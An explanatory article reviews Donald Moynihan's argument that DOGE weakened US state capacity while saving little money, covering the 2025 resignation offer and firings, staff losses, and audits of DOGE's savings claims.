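# Donald Moynihan's critique of DOGE and its effect on state capacity

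## Moynihan, DOGE and the meaning of state capacity

Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argued through 2025 and into 2026 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) damaged US state capacity and saved little money. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out the tasks it has set itself. President Donald Trump created DOGE as a White House effort in January 2025. Elon Musk led it at first, and it formally ended on July 4, 2026.

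Moynihan studies how public organizations work and why they so often frustrate the people who deal with them. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from Syracuse University, two decades of posts at Texas A&M, Wisconsin and Georgetown, and since 2024 a chair at Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. He and his wife, the sociologist Pamela Herd, coined the term "administrative burdens" for the learning, paperwork and stress that government imposes on people who need something from it. Their book on the subject came out in 2018, long before DOGE existed. Selker (2026), in *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, reports that the work was partly inspired by Moynihan's own experience as an immigrant from Ireland, when he could not make sense of his immigration forms despite his PhD in public administration.

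Moynihan criticized DOGE as events unfolded in quick, often angry posts in his newsletter, "Can We Still Govern?". His February 2025 article in The Atlantic, "The DOGE Project Will Backfire", made the case to a general audience. His academic pieces are calmer in tone and include the essay "Rescuing state capacity", a paper with Rachael Zuppke on the end of the US Agency for International Development, a short article on presidential power over the civil service, and a December 2025 article on how civil servants solve problems.

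### What DOGE was

The idea for DOGE came from Musk, who raised it three times while interviewing Trump on X in August 2024, according to a press account quoted in Moynihan's newsletter post *DOGE*, published around the inauguration. Musk and his first co-leader, Vivek Ramaswamy, had planned to work as outside volunteers, but Trump put the effort inside the White House. His January 20 executive order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (White House, 2025), renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, set up a temporary organization within it, and required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people. The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and software, and it does not mention cutting staff or spending.

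The office that DOGE took over, the Digital Service, already had a good reputation. The Obama administration created it in 2014 after the botched launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance site, and it lent engineers and designers to agencies, as Michigan Public's *With a new home for DOGE in the White House* (2025) reported.

Within weeks, DOGE was responsible for a mass resignation offer and the firing of probationary employees, who do not yet have full job protection. Musk left Washington in May 2025, according to Big Think. The temporary organization reached its end date on July 4, 2026. By then, about 200,000 federal employees had left through firings, buyouts and retirements, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026). Shortly before the end date, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told a House subcommittee that the administration did not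 plan to issue a closing report.

### What state capacity means

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, and Andrew Greenway give a standard definition of state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals (Pahlka and Greenway, 2025). People easily confuse this with the size of government.

Neither headcount nor spending is a good guide to state capacity. Elaine Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's "reinventing government" program, pointed out in Brookings' *The Future of Public Service* (2025), a forum at which Moynihan also spoke, that the federal workforce has stayed about the same size since the 1960s. Population and spending grew a great deal over that time, and technology and contractors handled the added work. Moynihan calculated at the same forum that firing a quarter of all federal employees would cut annual federal spending by about 1%,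 because most of the money goes to entitlements, defense, health care and purchases. An agency can therefore grow without getting better at anything, and it can lose a function by losing a small, inexpensive group of staff.

Rules are harder to classify, because an agency needs some of them to work at all, but they accumulate. Pahlka's favorite example, which Geyiktepe reports, is a state unemployment insurance system with 7,119 pages of regulations. When rules have accumulated like this, adding more lowers capacity even if no staff leave, and Moynihan complains that DOGE added more. At the Brookings forum he listed second reviews of hiring and spending decisions, blocked grants and new compliance demands. The clearest case is the Social Security Administration, where DOGE insisted on extra anti-fraud checks for claims made by phone. In *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, Moynihan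 cites reporting that the checks found two probable frauds in 110,000 calls and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%.

A weakness of the definition is that it doesn't specify whose goals count. *Endogenous State Capacity*, a post on the scholars' blog Broadstreet, describes a hypothetical state with a large, well-trained workforce whose long-held objectives clash with those of its leaders. Whether that state has high capacity depends on whose goals are used to judge it. A defender of DOGE could argue that it does not, and that removing such staff raises the elected president's capacity.

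Moynihan gets around this by naming tasks that hardly anyone disputes. The Ford School's *DOGE's greatest threats to government productivity and civil service workers* (2025) quotes the Atlantic article, in which the core tasks are to collect revenue, look after veterans, track the weather and keep travel, medicine, food and workplaces safe. This approach works well for tax collection and weather forecasts but less well for foreign aid, where the parties dispute the task itself. For foreign aid he needs his separate argument that Congress, not the president, decides whether an agency exists.

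### A slow threat and an urgent one

In *Rescuing state capacity*, Moynihan (2025) urges public policy scholars to stop treating administrative capacity as a given, as they tend to do, and describes two forces that erode it. The essay, which appeared in the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management without peer review, is best read as a framework. Moynihan named the same two forces in a talk before the 2024 election, so he did not build the framework to fit DOGE.

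The slow threat is proceduralism, in which rules, veto points and delays accumulate until officials cannot reach important goals. In *The Civil Service as a Problem-Solving Institution*, Moynihan (2025) explains that this is hard to stop because each rule has a decent reason behind it. Few people want to argue against freedom of information, public comment or protection from corruption in contracting, yet together these slow decisions and make officials cautious. He also describes "folk proceduralism", in which agencies write internal rules that go beyond what the law requires, and their staff come to believe over time that the law requires them. A general counsel willing to reread the statute can fix this without new legislation.

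The urgent threat is politicization, which makes loyalty to the president, and not competence, decide who works in government and how. Moynihan gives Trump's version three features:

- Personal loyalty: the president builds a machinery of power around himself and ranks loyalty above every other value.
- Governing by fear: officials spread conspiracy theories about the public sector and threaten individual public servants.
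- Weaker job protection: the line between political appointees and career civil servants blurs, so that a president can purge people he considers disloyal.

Moynihan argues that this affects services such as mail delivery through its effect on civil servants' expertise, drawing on the work of the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty. Much of what civil servants learn on the job has little value to a private employer, so a sensible person will spend years learning it only if the job is secure and someone will use the knowledge.

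Moynihan's best historical evidence is a 2024 study by Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu, which found that US postal deliveries became more reliable, with fewer errors, after the civil service reforms of the Gilded Age, mainly because turnover fell and workers gained experience. He also cites research from Trump's first term, when employees who saw their workplace becoming more political grew less likely to invest in expertise and more likely to think about leaving. The postal study is good evidence that stability helps in a routine job, but it doesn't show how much protection a modern agency needs. Moynihan grants that federal hiring under the present system can be painfully slow and that its screening often rewards applicants for describing themselves as excellent.

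### The hope of January 2025

Moynihan expected DOGE to go badly but did not rule out that it could succeed. Just before the inauguration he warned that it would be a disaster, and later admitted to "real ambivalence" about saying so. A couple of days afterwards, a Washington Post journalist asked him for best and worst cases. In his best case, talented people would arrive from Silicon Valley, Musk would bring visibility and political momentum, and together they would repair the government's digital services. In his newsletter he hoped that DOGE would become "the best version of itself", but he also wrote that it had not earned the benefit of the doubt, partly because he suspected its wealthy backers of wanting a government that served their own businesses.

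The hope was reasonable because Musk could have been the powerful patron that the "civic technologists" lacked. This movement of engineers and designers who join government to improve public services had worked inside federal agencies since 2014. Pahlka told NPR in January 2025 that DOGE seemed to be claiming far more power than the Digital Service ever had. She would have moved staff to more valuable work where software could take over their tasks, and she guessed that DOGE might lay them off instead. Either way, she said, government had long needed that kind of change.

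DOGE then removed most of the people who could have brought about the best case. Fortune (2025) reported that on February 14 it fired about a third of the Digital Service staff it had inherited, using an email from an anonymous account. Another 21 resigned in protest later that month. The administration also eliminated 18F, a team of in-house technology consultants. DOGE ended Direct File, a free online tax-filing tool that Moynihan says government technologists had built for less than a contractor would have charged. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* later judged a new drive to recruit technologists helpful but insufficient, and found that the old aversion to risk remained.

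Moynihan blames this more on ideology than on a lack of talent. He argues that DOGE's people assumed government was irredeemably wasteful and were unwilling to learn otherwise. His main example is Sahil Lavingia, a startup founder who joined DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs. DOGE fired Lavingia shortly after he told an interviewer that "the government works" and was less inefficient than he had expected.

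Moynihan also quotes Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, whose view is less convenient for his critique. Dickerson found DOGE's experience remarkably similar to his own. He thinks nobody should be proud of a government so dysfunctional that even Musk could not change it, and that career officials usually fail to remove even the obstacles they could remove.

### Was there capacity worth protecting?

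Dickerson's verdict is awkward for Moynihan, because a government that barely functions has less capacity to lose. Many people held that view before DOGE. The Niskanen Center's *State Capacity* (2021) blamed the government's weakness on the right's contempt for public service and the left's zeal for citizen input, which had become a "vetocracy". According to American Affairs' *Accounting for State Capacity*, most political scientists think the United States has less state capacity now than in the early twentieth century.

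At a Harvard event with Moynihan, which Selker describes, Pahlka called for "further dismantling the administrative state in service of state capacity" before anyone rushes to rebuild. Many civil servants, she said, had welcomed the thought of someone taking a chainsaw to the constraints that kept them from serving the public, but that never happened. She wants reformers to keep DOGE's boldness and speed, and she fears that they will believe DOGE's claim that the dismantling is done and put everything back.

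In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government*, the economist Tyler Cowen took the idea further. He said that in about forty years of living near Washington he had not seen anyone succeed in reforming the regulatory process. Perhaps, he suggested, the only way is to break a lot of things, let the next administration repair some of them, and be glad of it a decade or so later. Pahlka did not take a position. Cowen's approach depends on being able to repair what is broken, and the Brookings panel disagreed about whether that is possible. Kamarck thought everything was reversible until Congress wrote it into law. Moynihan replied that when people with five or ten years of expertise leave, whoever takes the job four years later will not have their knowledge.

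In *A conversation with Jen Pahlka*, Moynihan gave Pahlka a more political answer. He called DOGE a "smash and grab" and wanted reformers to define themselves against it, as people who serve and build. He also doubted that her responsible boldness had a sponsor, because he could not picture a progressive equivalent of Trump, who cared little for the niceties of governing and had the world's richest man at his side. At Harvard he voiced the opposite fear to hers, that the public will lump real problems of bureaucracy together with the attack on it, and that honest criticism will become harder.

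Moynihan and Pahlka barely differ on DOGE's record. Pahlka argues that it cut the workforce but left all the unproductive work in place, and she told KFF Health News that the cuts were "very indiscriminate". Both want fewer procedures, better hiring and more technologists on the government's payroll. Pahlka describes a vendor that proposed to charge $8 million for a website that a government leader had built in about an hour. But she also credits the government with keeping air travel so safe that passengers never think about it.

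Her objection narrows Moynihan's starting point without overturning it. The staff's knowledge deserved protection, but much of the procedure around them did not. If anything, her account makes the cuts look worse, because when a team loses a tenth of its people and none of its paperwork, each remaining person has about 11% more paperwork. Her objection is stronger against the remedy, since bringing back the 2024 staff under the 2024 rules would restore a government that both of them had described as failing.

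### The critique in four premises

Moynihan does not number his steps, but the whole argument is already present in a newsletter post that he wrote during the firings of probationary employees in early 2025. In order, it runs:

1. State capacity rests on experienced staff, whose knowledge of a policy field, an organization and its tasks is slow to rebuild.
2. DOGE removed such staff without any serious analysis of what they did.
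3. The savings were small, because federal payroll is a small part of federal spending.
4. The pattern of the cuts shows a political aim: to weaken the regulation of private interests and strengthen a presidency built on personal power.

If the claims about staff and savings hold, DOGE made the government worse at its work and saved it little money. The claim about motive is meant to support a stronger conclusion, that DOGE was never an efficiency project but, in Moynihan's words, "a political control project". A reader can accept that DOGE did this damage and still attribute it to haste and ignorance, of which Moynihan himself gives many examples.

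## Firings, resignations and the loss of institutional knowledge

DOGE shrank the federal workforce mostly by getting people to resign. The mass firing of new staff drew more attention, but by January 2026 about nineteen people had left through deferred resignation for every one dismissed during probation. These figures come from *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, based on the records of 22 large agencies. The difference matters for Moynihan's argument about lost knowledge because the resignation offer went to people with decades of experience, while most of the staff fired in February 2025 had been in their posts for less than two years.

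### The offer to resign

On January 28, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, emailed its "Fork in the Road" offer to more than two million civil servants. Under the terms in OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025), anyone who replied "Resign" would keep full pay and benefits until September 30, whatever their workload, and would be exempt from the new order to return to the office. OPM excluded military personnel, postal workers and staff in immigration enforcement and national security, and agencies could exclude others. Baehler (2026), in *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in*, traces the idea to an email that Musk used to cut Twitter's payroll in 2022.

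Employees had reason to read the offer as a threat. In the same email, OPM predicted that most agencies would shrink and declined to promise that anyone's job or agency would survive. Employees who stayed might lose their jobs by summer without getting the eight months' pay.

The promise of pay was also legally uncertain. OPB (2025) reported that agencies acknowledged having no guaranteed funding past March. OPM replied on February 4 in *Legality of Deferred Resignation Program* (2025) that its assurances bound the government and that employees could ask to withdraw their resignations if the government broke them. A federal court pushed the deadline back to February 10 and then let the program go ahead. Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update*, written by employee-side lawyers, reports that the court required such disputes to go to an administrative board first, so it did not settle whether the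 offer was lawful. More than a year later, a First Circuit judge asked what would happen if a court undid the program after everyone had left, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*.

About 75,000 people accepted the first offer. Several agencies then made offers of their own, and the total had reached nearly 144,000 by the middle of 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). GAO counted about 129,000 who had left by early January 2026. Baehler gives a higher range of 150,000 to 200,000 acceptances, but GAO's figure is the better guide to departures because it is based on personnel records, although it leaves out two agencies that sent no data. The number is still growing, since some agencies made new offers in 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Buyouts Paid $11 Billion for Not Working, Report Says* (2026) noted.

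In *The Forced Fork and the Choice to Stay*, written while the resignation offer was still open, Moynihan called the offer "bad for public sector capacity". He included a letter from an anonymous federal employee who saw no workforce planning, no assessment of which services would suffer, and no strategy for keeping the best people or filling the hardest jobs. Someone at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, told Moynihan that the colleagues looking to leave were most often those with more institutional knowledge.

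An open resignation offer lets employees decide which jobs fall vacant, and it is most attractive to people who can retire soon or find other work easily. But if, as Moynihan's own theory holds, much of what civil servants know is worthless to a private employer, then mid-career specialists have weaker outside options than he fears, and the heaviest losses should be among technologists and people near retirement. The anecdotes are also mixed. A Commerce Department employee told him that the email had "galvanized us into staying". GAO's count doesn't measure experience, so how much knowledge was lost with the 129,000 still has to be inferred.

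### Firing the newest staff

OPM turned to probationary employees in the second week of February. Moynihan estimates that they made up about a tenth of the civilian workforce. Most were in their first year, but some were experienced people who had recently changed posts. Their weaker job protection made them easy to dismiss. Trump officials also argued that these employees had not yet built up years of experience critical to their agencies (The Washington Times, 2025). This is a fair reply to Moynihan, but only a partial one. Somebody eight months into a job knows less than a colleague of twenty years, but the agency still loses the money it spent recruiting and training the new employee, and the person who would one day have replaced that colleague.

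In *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used OPM's internal emails to reconstruct how it ran the firings. On January 20, OPM gave agencies four days to list their probationary staff. On February 12, it told them to finish the dismissals by the end of the next day, and later extended the deadline to February 17. It wanted agencies to dismiss all probationary staff they had not identified as "mission-critical".

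Agencies across the government fired 25,406 people in less than a month, and they had to ask for exceptions to keep staff. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, decided in January that all 20 of the board's probationary employees should stay. She had to write again in February to explain that 13 of them were working on the recent midair collision in Washington. An OPM adviser replied that it was "[f]ine to exempt them".

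OPM also supplied a template letter telling the employee that the dismissal was "based on your performance". OPM told agencies that no particular performance rating was necessary, and Alsup found no performance problem in the record for anyone dismissed under the directive. At the IRS, an inspector general found that 99.5% of 7,300 fired probationers had either reviews of at least "fully successful" or no review, according to Nextgov's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees they were fired* (2025). Moynihan mentions a new hire at the Small Business Administration who was said to have performed badly before working a single day.

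All this supports, with some qualification, Moynihan's claim that DOGE removed staff without serious analysis. Alsup's findings are about OPM, not DOGE itself, though Moynihan regards OPM as a shell under DOGE's control. The exemptions also did some good, because the Justice Department kept all of its roughly 10,500 probationary employees.

The litigation has been slow. In March 2025, Alsup ordered six agencies to reinstate fired workers, and a judge in Maryland issued a broader order. Higher courts lifted both orders in April because of doubts about who could sue and where, without deciding whether the firings were lawful, as Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) explained. Alsup decided that question on September 12, ruling that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their staff. He did not order reinstatement,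 because the Supreme Court had made clear it would overrule him and because many of the workers had new jobs. Instead, he ordered the agencies to tell each worker in writing that "You were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance."

The government has asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Alsup's ruling. It argues that OPM acted within its powers and that the workers are "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. GAO listed the appeal as ongoing in June 2026, and the ruling is the latest decision on OPM's role.

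Other cases concern whether the firings were in fact layoffs. Formal layoffs, called reductions in force, have their own rules, and the Merit Systems Protection Board hears complaints from federal staff who say an agency broke them. In the Homeland Security case, the board's judge reasoned that the board could not hear such a complaint because the department had never followed the layoff procedure. By that reasoning, an agency can avoid review by ignoring the rules completely. The law firm Gupta Wessler (2026) challenged the result in a July brief to the Federal Circuit for workers from Homeland Security and the Interior Department. The court will probably hear argument in 2027.

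Defense One (2025) reported that most of the fired probationary employees had got their jobs back and were still at work in August 2025, although the Commerce, health and housing departments had fired theirs a second time. The lawyers at Federal Worker Rights credit the lawsuits with saving about 17,000 jobs.

### How many people left

Moynihan's *A Year On* uses OPM's totals, which show that 322,049 employees left between the inauguration and the end of 2025, for a net loss of about 220,000 after new hires. GAO counted about 378,000 departures and a net decline of nearly 256,000, or 11%, but it covered slightly different dates and collected its data differently. GAO also breaks down the departures by how people left.

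| How they left | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retirement or resignation | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary posts | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement during a reorganization or layoff | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Reduction in force | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Everything else | 13,487 | 3.6% |

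Moynihan concedes that some of the decline would have happened without DOGE, though he thinks Musk made it faster and deeper. In the table, deferred resignations, early retirements, probationary dismissals and reductions in force add up to about 40% of departures, which is a rough estimate of DOGE's share. The true share could be smaller, since some people who took deferred resignation were about to retire anyway, or larger, since some of the "ordinary" leavers must have gone because they were afraid or fed up.

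Agencies normally replace people who retire, but in 2025 Trump also restricted most hiring and ordered agencies to plan for one new employee for every four who left. The Social Security Administration lost 8,146 people that year and hired 91.

### The nuclear security case

Moynihan's post on the February firings lists management lessons, the first of which is not to fire the people who look after nuclear weapons. Each lesson is the opposite of something DOGE did.

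The National Nuclear Security Administration manages the US nuclear stockpile. Moynihan cites press reports that DOGE dismissed about 300 of its federal staff, or one in five. Managers had 200 characters to explain why each job mattered, and Trump officials who did not understand the positions rejected the vast majority of these explanations. Those dismissed included staff who inspect weapons and oversee the contractors who build them, and others who plan for emergencies at weapons sites. The dismissals took effect immediately, and the staff lost their government email.

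After members of Congress objected, the administration reversed the firings. It then struggled to notify the employees, because it had shut down their email accounts and DOGE had no other contact details for them. One employee who got the news told reporters they would return but leave as soon as they found another job. Another was "just waiting to be re-fired". Some of the agency's personnel officials had already resigned, frustrated at having to tell colleagues, falsely, that they had performed badly.

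This episode would hardly show up in a table of departures, but Moynihan thinks it made the returning staff less willing to stay. He doesn't say how many of them later quit, and a few quotations can't establish the number.

### What rehiring restores

Musk's habit in business was to cut staff deeply and rehire people if he had gone too far. Moynihan thinks this can work at a social media company, where a couple of hours offline does little harm, but fails in government, where some failures are irreversible and expertise is slow to replace. An agency that fires someone after a year of training wastes that year and must pay to train a replacement.

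Moynihan also argues that the cuts damage trust. One Small Business Administration employee with nearly flawless reviews received a dismissal notice on a Friday, a retraction on Monday and two more dismissal notices on Tuesday. Others rearranged their lives to obey the return-to-office order and lost their jobs when they arrived. Colleagues who see this have less reason to invest in the job, and outsiders have less reason to apply. The argument is plausible and fits the research from Trump's first term that Moynihan cites elsewhere, but the effect on recruitment after 2025 is a prediction.

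One objection is that agencies have been hiring people back. Fowler (2025) reported in *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* that some were doing so by September 2025. FedManager's *Deferred Resignation Price Tag Tops $11 Billion* reports that at least ten agencies, including the Labor Department, the health department and the tax agency, later rehired people who had taken the resignation offer. Baehler cites a Brookings tally, based on news reports, of more than 25,000 firings that agencies then messily tried to reverse.

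Rehiring the same person is the best case, because the agency recovers nearly all of the knowledge, though not whatever trust it has lost. A new recruit needs training from experienced staff, which is a problem when a department has lost many people at once. The health department went from 93,035 employees to 74,795 in about a year, and hired only 2,884. Even if it filled every vacancy immediately, close to a fifth of its staff would be newcomers or returners. Still, most of them would be competent in a year or two, so Moynihan's case is much stronger for senior specialists than for the many federal jobs that people can learn quickly.

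Rehiring also supports Moynihan's complaint about planning, because an agency that pays someone to stay at home for months and then takes them back did not know which jobs it needed.

### AI as a replacement for staff

DOGE's supporters expected technology to fill the gaps. In February 2025, Moynihan mocked the idea that DOGE would fire everyone and then work out better ways to do the job "using, uh, AI and such", and answered, "There is no plan." He was criticizing the lack of preparation, not claiming that AI was incapable of the work. That claim would have been harder to defend by late 2026, when the best AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

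Progress in AI weakens Moynihan's argument about rebuilding. A recruit with a good AI system can learn written rules and old case files much faster than one who started in 2024. The system helps less with what nobody wrote down, such as which contractor's reports need a second look, and somebody still has to know the job well enough to notice its mistakes.

The evidence on the plan itself favors Moynihan. The Biden administration had been recruiting AI specialists, and in April 2024 a federal task force projected 750 new hires in AI and supporting roles by September 2025. Brookings found that about a quarter of federal job listings that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later. It infers from these dates that many of the people who filled those jobs were still on probation when the firings began in February 2025, but it does not count how many lost their jobs. Brookings also argues that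 DOGE gave employees a reason to resist AI by presenting it as a way to cut staff.

The US Tech Force, the administration's later drive to recruit technologists, is a two-year program for engineers. Brookings warns that reluctant officials can wait for temporary experts to leave.

### Did big things break?

In February 2025, Moynihan predicted that "some big stuff" would soon "start to break in observable ways". He worried about the loss of 1,300 officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, including disease trackers, and about the Forest Service doing fewer preventive burns. He also expected damage without any single moment of failure, especially in science. Together, the two predictions are hard to refute, because even a year without a visible failure would be consistent with the second.

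Social Security is a reasonable place to look for the effects of staff losses, since so many people would notice if it failed. Its staff fell from 57,952 to 49,988 in about a year, a loss of nearly 14%. Government Executive reported in February 2026 that the agency had moved hundreds of employees onto its national phone line and was still struggling to keep up with demand. The service was under strain but had not collapsed. The clearest before-and-after figure is the slowdown in retirement claims, but DOGE's phone checks caused it, so it is better evidence of the harm done by added procedure than by lost staff. Waiting times alone could also mislead, because staff who move to the phones leave other work undone.

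The Education Department's civil rights office fits the prediction better. Baehler reports that it spent $40 million in 2025 paying employees to stay home, and in December recalled 200 of them to deal with a fast-growing backlog of complaints. The delays would have been obvious to people waiting for a decision but not to most of the country. Baehler is a harsh critic of the cuts, but looking back over the first year, she stopped short of calling the federal government fully broken.

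## What DOGE claimed to save and what it saved

Shortly before the 2024 election, Musk estimated that a second Trump administration could cut "at least" $2 trillion a year, or about 30% of federal spending. In February 2025 he halved the target to $1 trillion. At a Cabinet meeting in April he said he expected $150 billion in savings in fiscal year 2026. *Even by Elon Musk's Own Demonstrably Unreliable Estimation*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, put that at about 2% of a year's spending.

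In its final tally, DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion. According to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), it itemized only about half of that, or $110 billion: $61 billion from contracts, $49 billion from grants and a small amount from leases. DOGE attributed the rest to broad categories such as workforce cuts, interest, asset sales and "regulatory savings". As *Reason* pointed out, an asset sale brings in money only once, and lighter regulation need not reduce government spending. DOGE also mixed one-year savings with savings spread over several years. It did not answer GAO's questions. No closing report is planned, so DOGE's website is the nearest thing to an official account.

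### How a contract became a saving

DOGE published its itemized claims on a web page called the "Wall of Receipts", launched on February 17, 2025. For contracts, it said it took the ceiling value, the most a contract allows the government to spend, and subtracted what the government had already committed to pay. It counted the difference as savings, as if the government would otherwise have spent the full ceiling. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compared this to canceling a credit card with a $20,000 limit and claiming to have saved $20,000, according to Gizmodo's *DOGE Has Wasted Billions While Saving Only a Fraction*.

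DOGE used this method to calculate its claimed saving on a migrant shelter in Pecos, Texas. The contract had a ceiling of $3.3 billion, and the government had committed $428 million, so DOGE claimed the difference of about $2.9 billion. Firstpost's *Faulty math and accounting tricks* (2025) reported that the contract was due for review that November and that canceling it could save at most about $126 million before then. The saving would be larger if the government would otherwise have renewed the contract, but nobody knows whether it would have, or how much it would have spent.

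DOGE combined this error with double counting for a contract at the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The contract paid for checks on whether aid programs worked, and several companies competed for tasks under a shared ceiling of $655 million. DOGE entered the full ceiling three times, for a total of $1.96 billion. CBS News' *DOGE team's "wall of receipts" shows errors in tallying billions in savings* reports that the agency had spent around $400 million over four years and was likely to spend little more. Even if the agency would otherwise have spent the full $655 million, canceling the contract would have saved about $255 million, or 13% of the claim.

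Reporters found other kinds of error within days of the launch. NPR checked the list against a federal procurement database and found that just over half of the contracts on it had not yet been terminated, according to MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn’t add up* (2025). Several of the largest claims had little or no basis.

| Entry | DOGE's claim | What had happened | Source |
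|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an immigration enforcement office | $8 billion | A clerical error: the ceiling was $8 million, with $4.5 million unspent | MPR News |
| Technical support for the tax agency | $1.9 billion | The Biden administration had already ended the contract | Reason |
| Computer support for military clinics | $1.76 billion | The contract continued unchanged | GAO |
| Grant to a vaccine nonprofit | $1.75 billion | The nonprofit said it had already received all the money | Reason |
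| Personnel work for OPM | $318 million | OPM had invited bids but never awarded a contract | Reason |

DOGE corrected the $8 billion error within two days, and Musk had said beforehand that there would be mistakes and that his team would fix them quickly. DOGE was less careful later. It removed the tax agency contract from the list after The New York Times pointed out the problem, then put it back. DOGE had agreed that the military clinics contract should continue, but the claimed saving was still online in August 2026, as Defense News (2026) reported.

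Foley (2025) reported for the Associated Press that nearly 40% of the first 1,125 canceled contracts would save nothing, in most cases because the government had already spent the money. This common criticism is weaker than it sounds because DOGE's own data listed those contracts at zero savings, so they inflated the number of cancellations but not the dollar total.

### What the audits found

In August 2025, Politico compared DOGE's contract claims with federal spending records. DOGE was then claiming to have saved about $54 billion on contracts, but it had withheld the details needed to identify about 40% of that, which left $32.7 billion to check. Politico could verify only about $1.4 billion of savings. It also found that agencies had lowered contract ceilings by about $14 billion, according to Firstpost. The eventual savings may be more than $1.4 billion, since a lower ceiling can prevent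 later spending, but they are probably less than $14 billion. A White House spokesman replied that the administration's figures were "rigorously scrubbed" with agency officials.

In December 2025, four New York Times reporters examined DOGE's claim to have made more than 29,000 cuts. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s DOGE Gutted Federal Agencies, Cancelled Major Programs* says they found that federal spending had gone up. Moynihan calls their work perhaps "the definitive analysis". He summarizes them as finding that DOGE counted some cuts twice, took credit for contracts that were expiring or that the Biden administration had ended, and listed programs that still existed.

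In the most thorough audit, from August 2026, GAO found that only 43% of the claimed contract savings came from contracts that agencies had fully or partly terminated. Another $27.4 billion, or 45%, came from contracts that federal records did not show as terminated. Those records are imperfect because USAID lost the staff who would have updated them, but *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess* (Burgat, 2026) reports that without USAID's contracts, that 45% share is still 39%. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of its grant savings, and said it could not tell from the data whether the grant savings were too high or too low.

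GAO also examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the health department in detail. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings on them, but the agencies had recovered $77.8 million, about 1%. Of that, $50.2 million came from a COVID-19 testing contract on which DOGE had claimed no savings. The agencies had recovered about $27.6 million on the contracts where DOGE did claim savings. GAO drew most of this sample from the largest claims, so the 1% can't be applied to DOGE's whole list.

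The agencies had also lowered contract ceilings in the sample by several billion dollars, but those savings are uncertain. The Air Force took $3.75 billion off the ceiling of a $12.5 billion computer modernization contract, but an official said the Air Force could raise the ceiling again if needed. In another case, an agency cut $28.4 million of work from a contract and later gave the same company $27.4 million, without competition, to do the same work.

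Leases were the one category in which GAO could calculate a total. DOGE claimed $113 million in savings, but its own entries added up to $53.5 million, and GAO put the savings at $31.8 million before moving costs and termination fees. At least one cancellation raised costs. The agency decided to stay, but the landlord refused to withdraw the termination, and the new lease cost over $1.5 million a year more.

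Even money an agency recovers from a contract does not automatically reduce the deficit. Agencies must spend what Congress gives them, so the money usually goes to something else unless Congress takes it back. Congress did this once for DOGE's cuts, in July 2025, when it canceled $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

### The payroll arithmetic

Moynihan's main explanation for the small savings is that federal salaries make up only about 5% to 6% of spending, which would limit savings even if DOGE's bookkeeping had been perfect. Firing a quarter of the staff would save between 1.25% and 1.5% of spending, slightly more than the 1% he gave in February 2025. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported DOGE's goals, estimates that a 10% staff cut would save about $40 billion a year. At that rate, cutting a quarter would save $100 billion, or about 1.5% of a $6.75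 trillion budget.

GAO found that the actual net loss of staff was about 11%. The same arithmetic puts the savings at roughly $37 billion to $45 billion a year, if those who left earned average pay and no contractors replaced them. That is far below Musk's targets, but it may be DOGE's largest lasting saving, because the government saves money every year a post stays empty. Moynihan's verdict that DOGE made "no meaningful impact on spending" is fair when measured against the promised $1 trillion, though $40 billion a year is still a lot of money.

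How long the savings last depends on hiring. The government posted more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, up from about 68,000 in the last five months of 2025, according to The Fiscal Times. The health department, which laid off about 10,000 people in 2025, aimed to hire 12,000 in 2026.

Cato also looked for DOGE's effect in the Treasury's monthly accounts. Federal employment fell by 271,000, or 9%, between January and November 2025. Over the same eleven months, the government spent about $248 billion more than a year earlier, after inflation. Benefit programs grow without any new decision, so that increase alone doesn't prove that DOGE failed. Cato's better evidence is that spending stayed close to what the Congressional Budget Office had projected in June 2024, with no visible change when DOGE began.

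However, the period was too short to assess the payroll savings. Almost 60% of the job losses came in October, when people who had accepted the resignation offer left the payroll, so the government had saved at most two months of their salaries. A full year of data would show more of the savings, though $40 billion would still be hard to detect in a budget of nearly $7 trillion.

### What the cuts cost

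Moynihan treated the IRS as a simple test of whether DOGE wanted efficiency. Each additional dollar spent on tax enforcement brings in $5 to $9, by his figures. At that rate, cutting $1 billion from enforcement would lose $5 billion to $9 billion in revenue and add $4 billion to $8 billion to the deficit. This return applies to enforcement work, not to every job at the agency.

The IRS had been rebuilding under Biden after years of decline. In 2025 it lost more than a quarter of its staff, and by mid-2026 it had permission to fast-track hiring 8,000 people. The reversal suggests that the agency had cut posts it needed, as Moynihan had warned.

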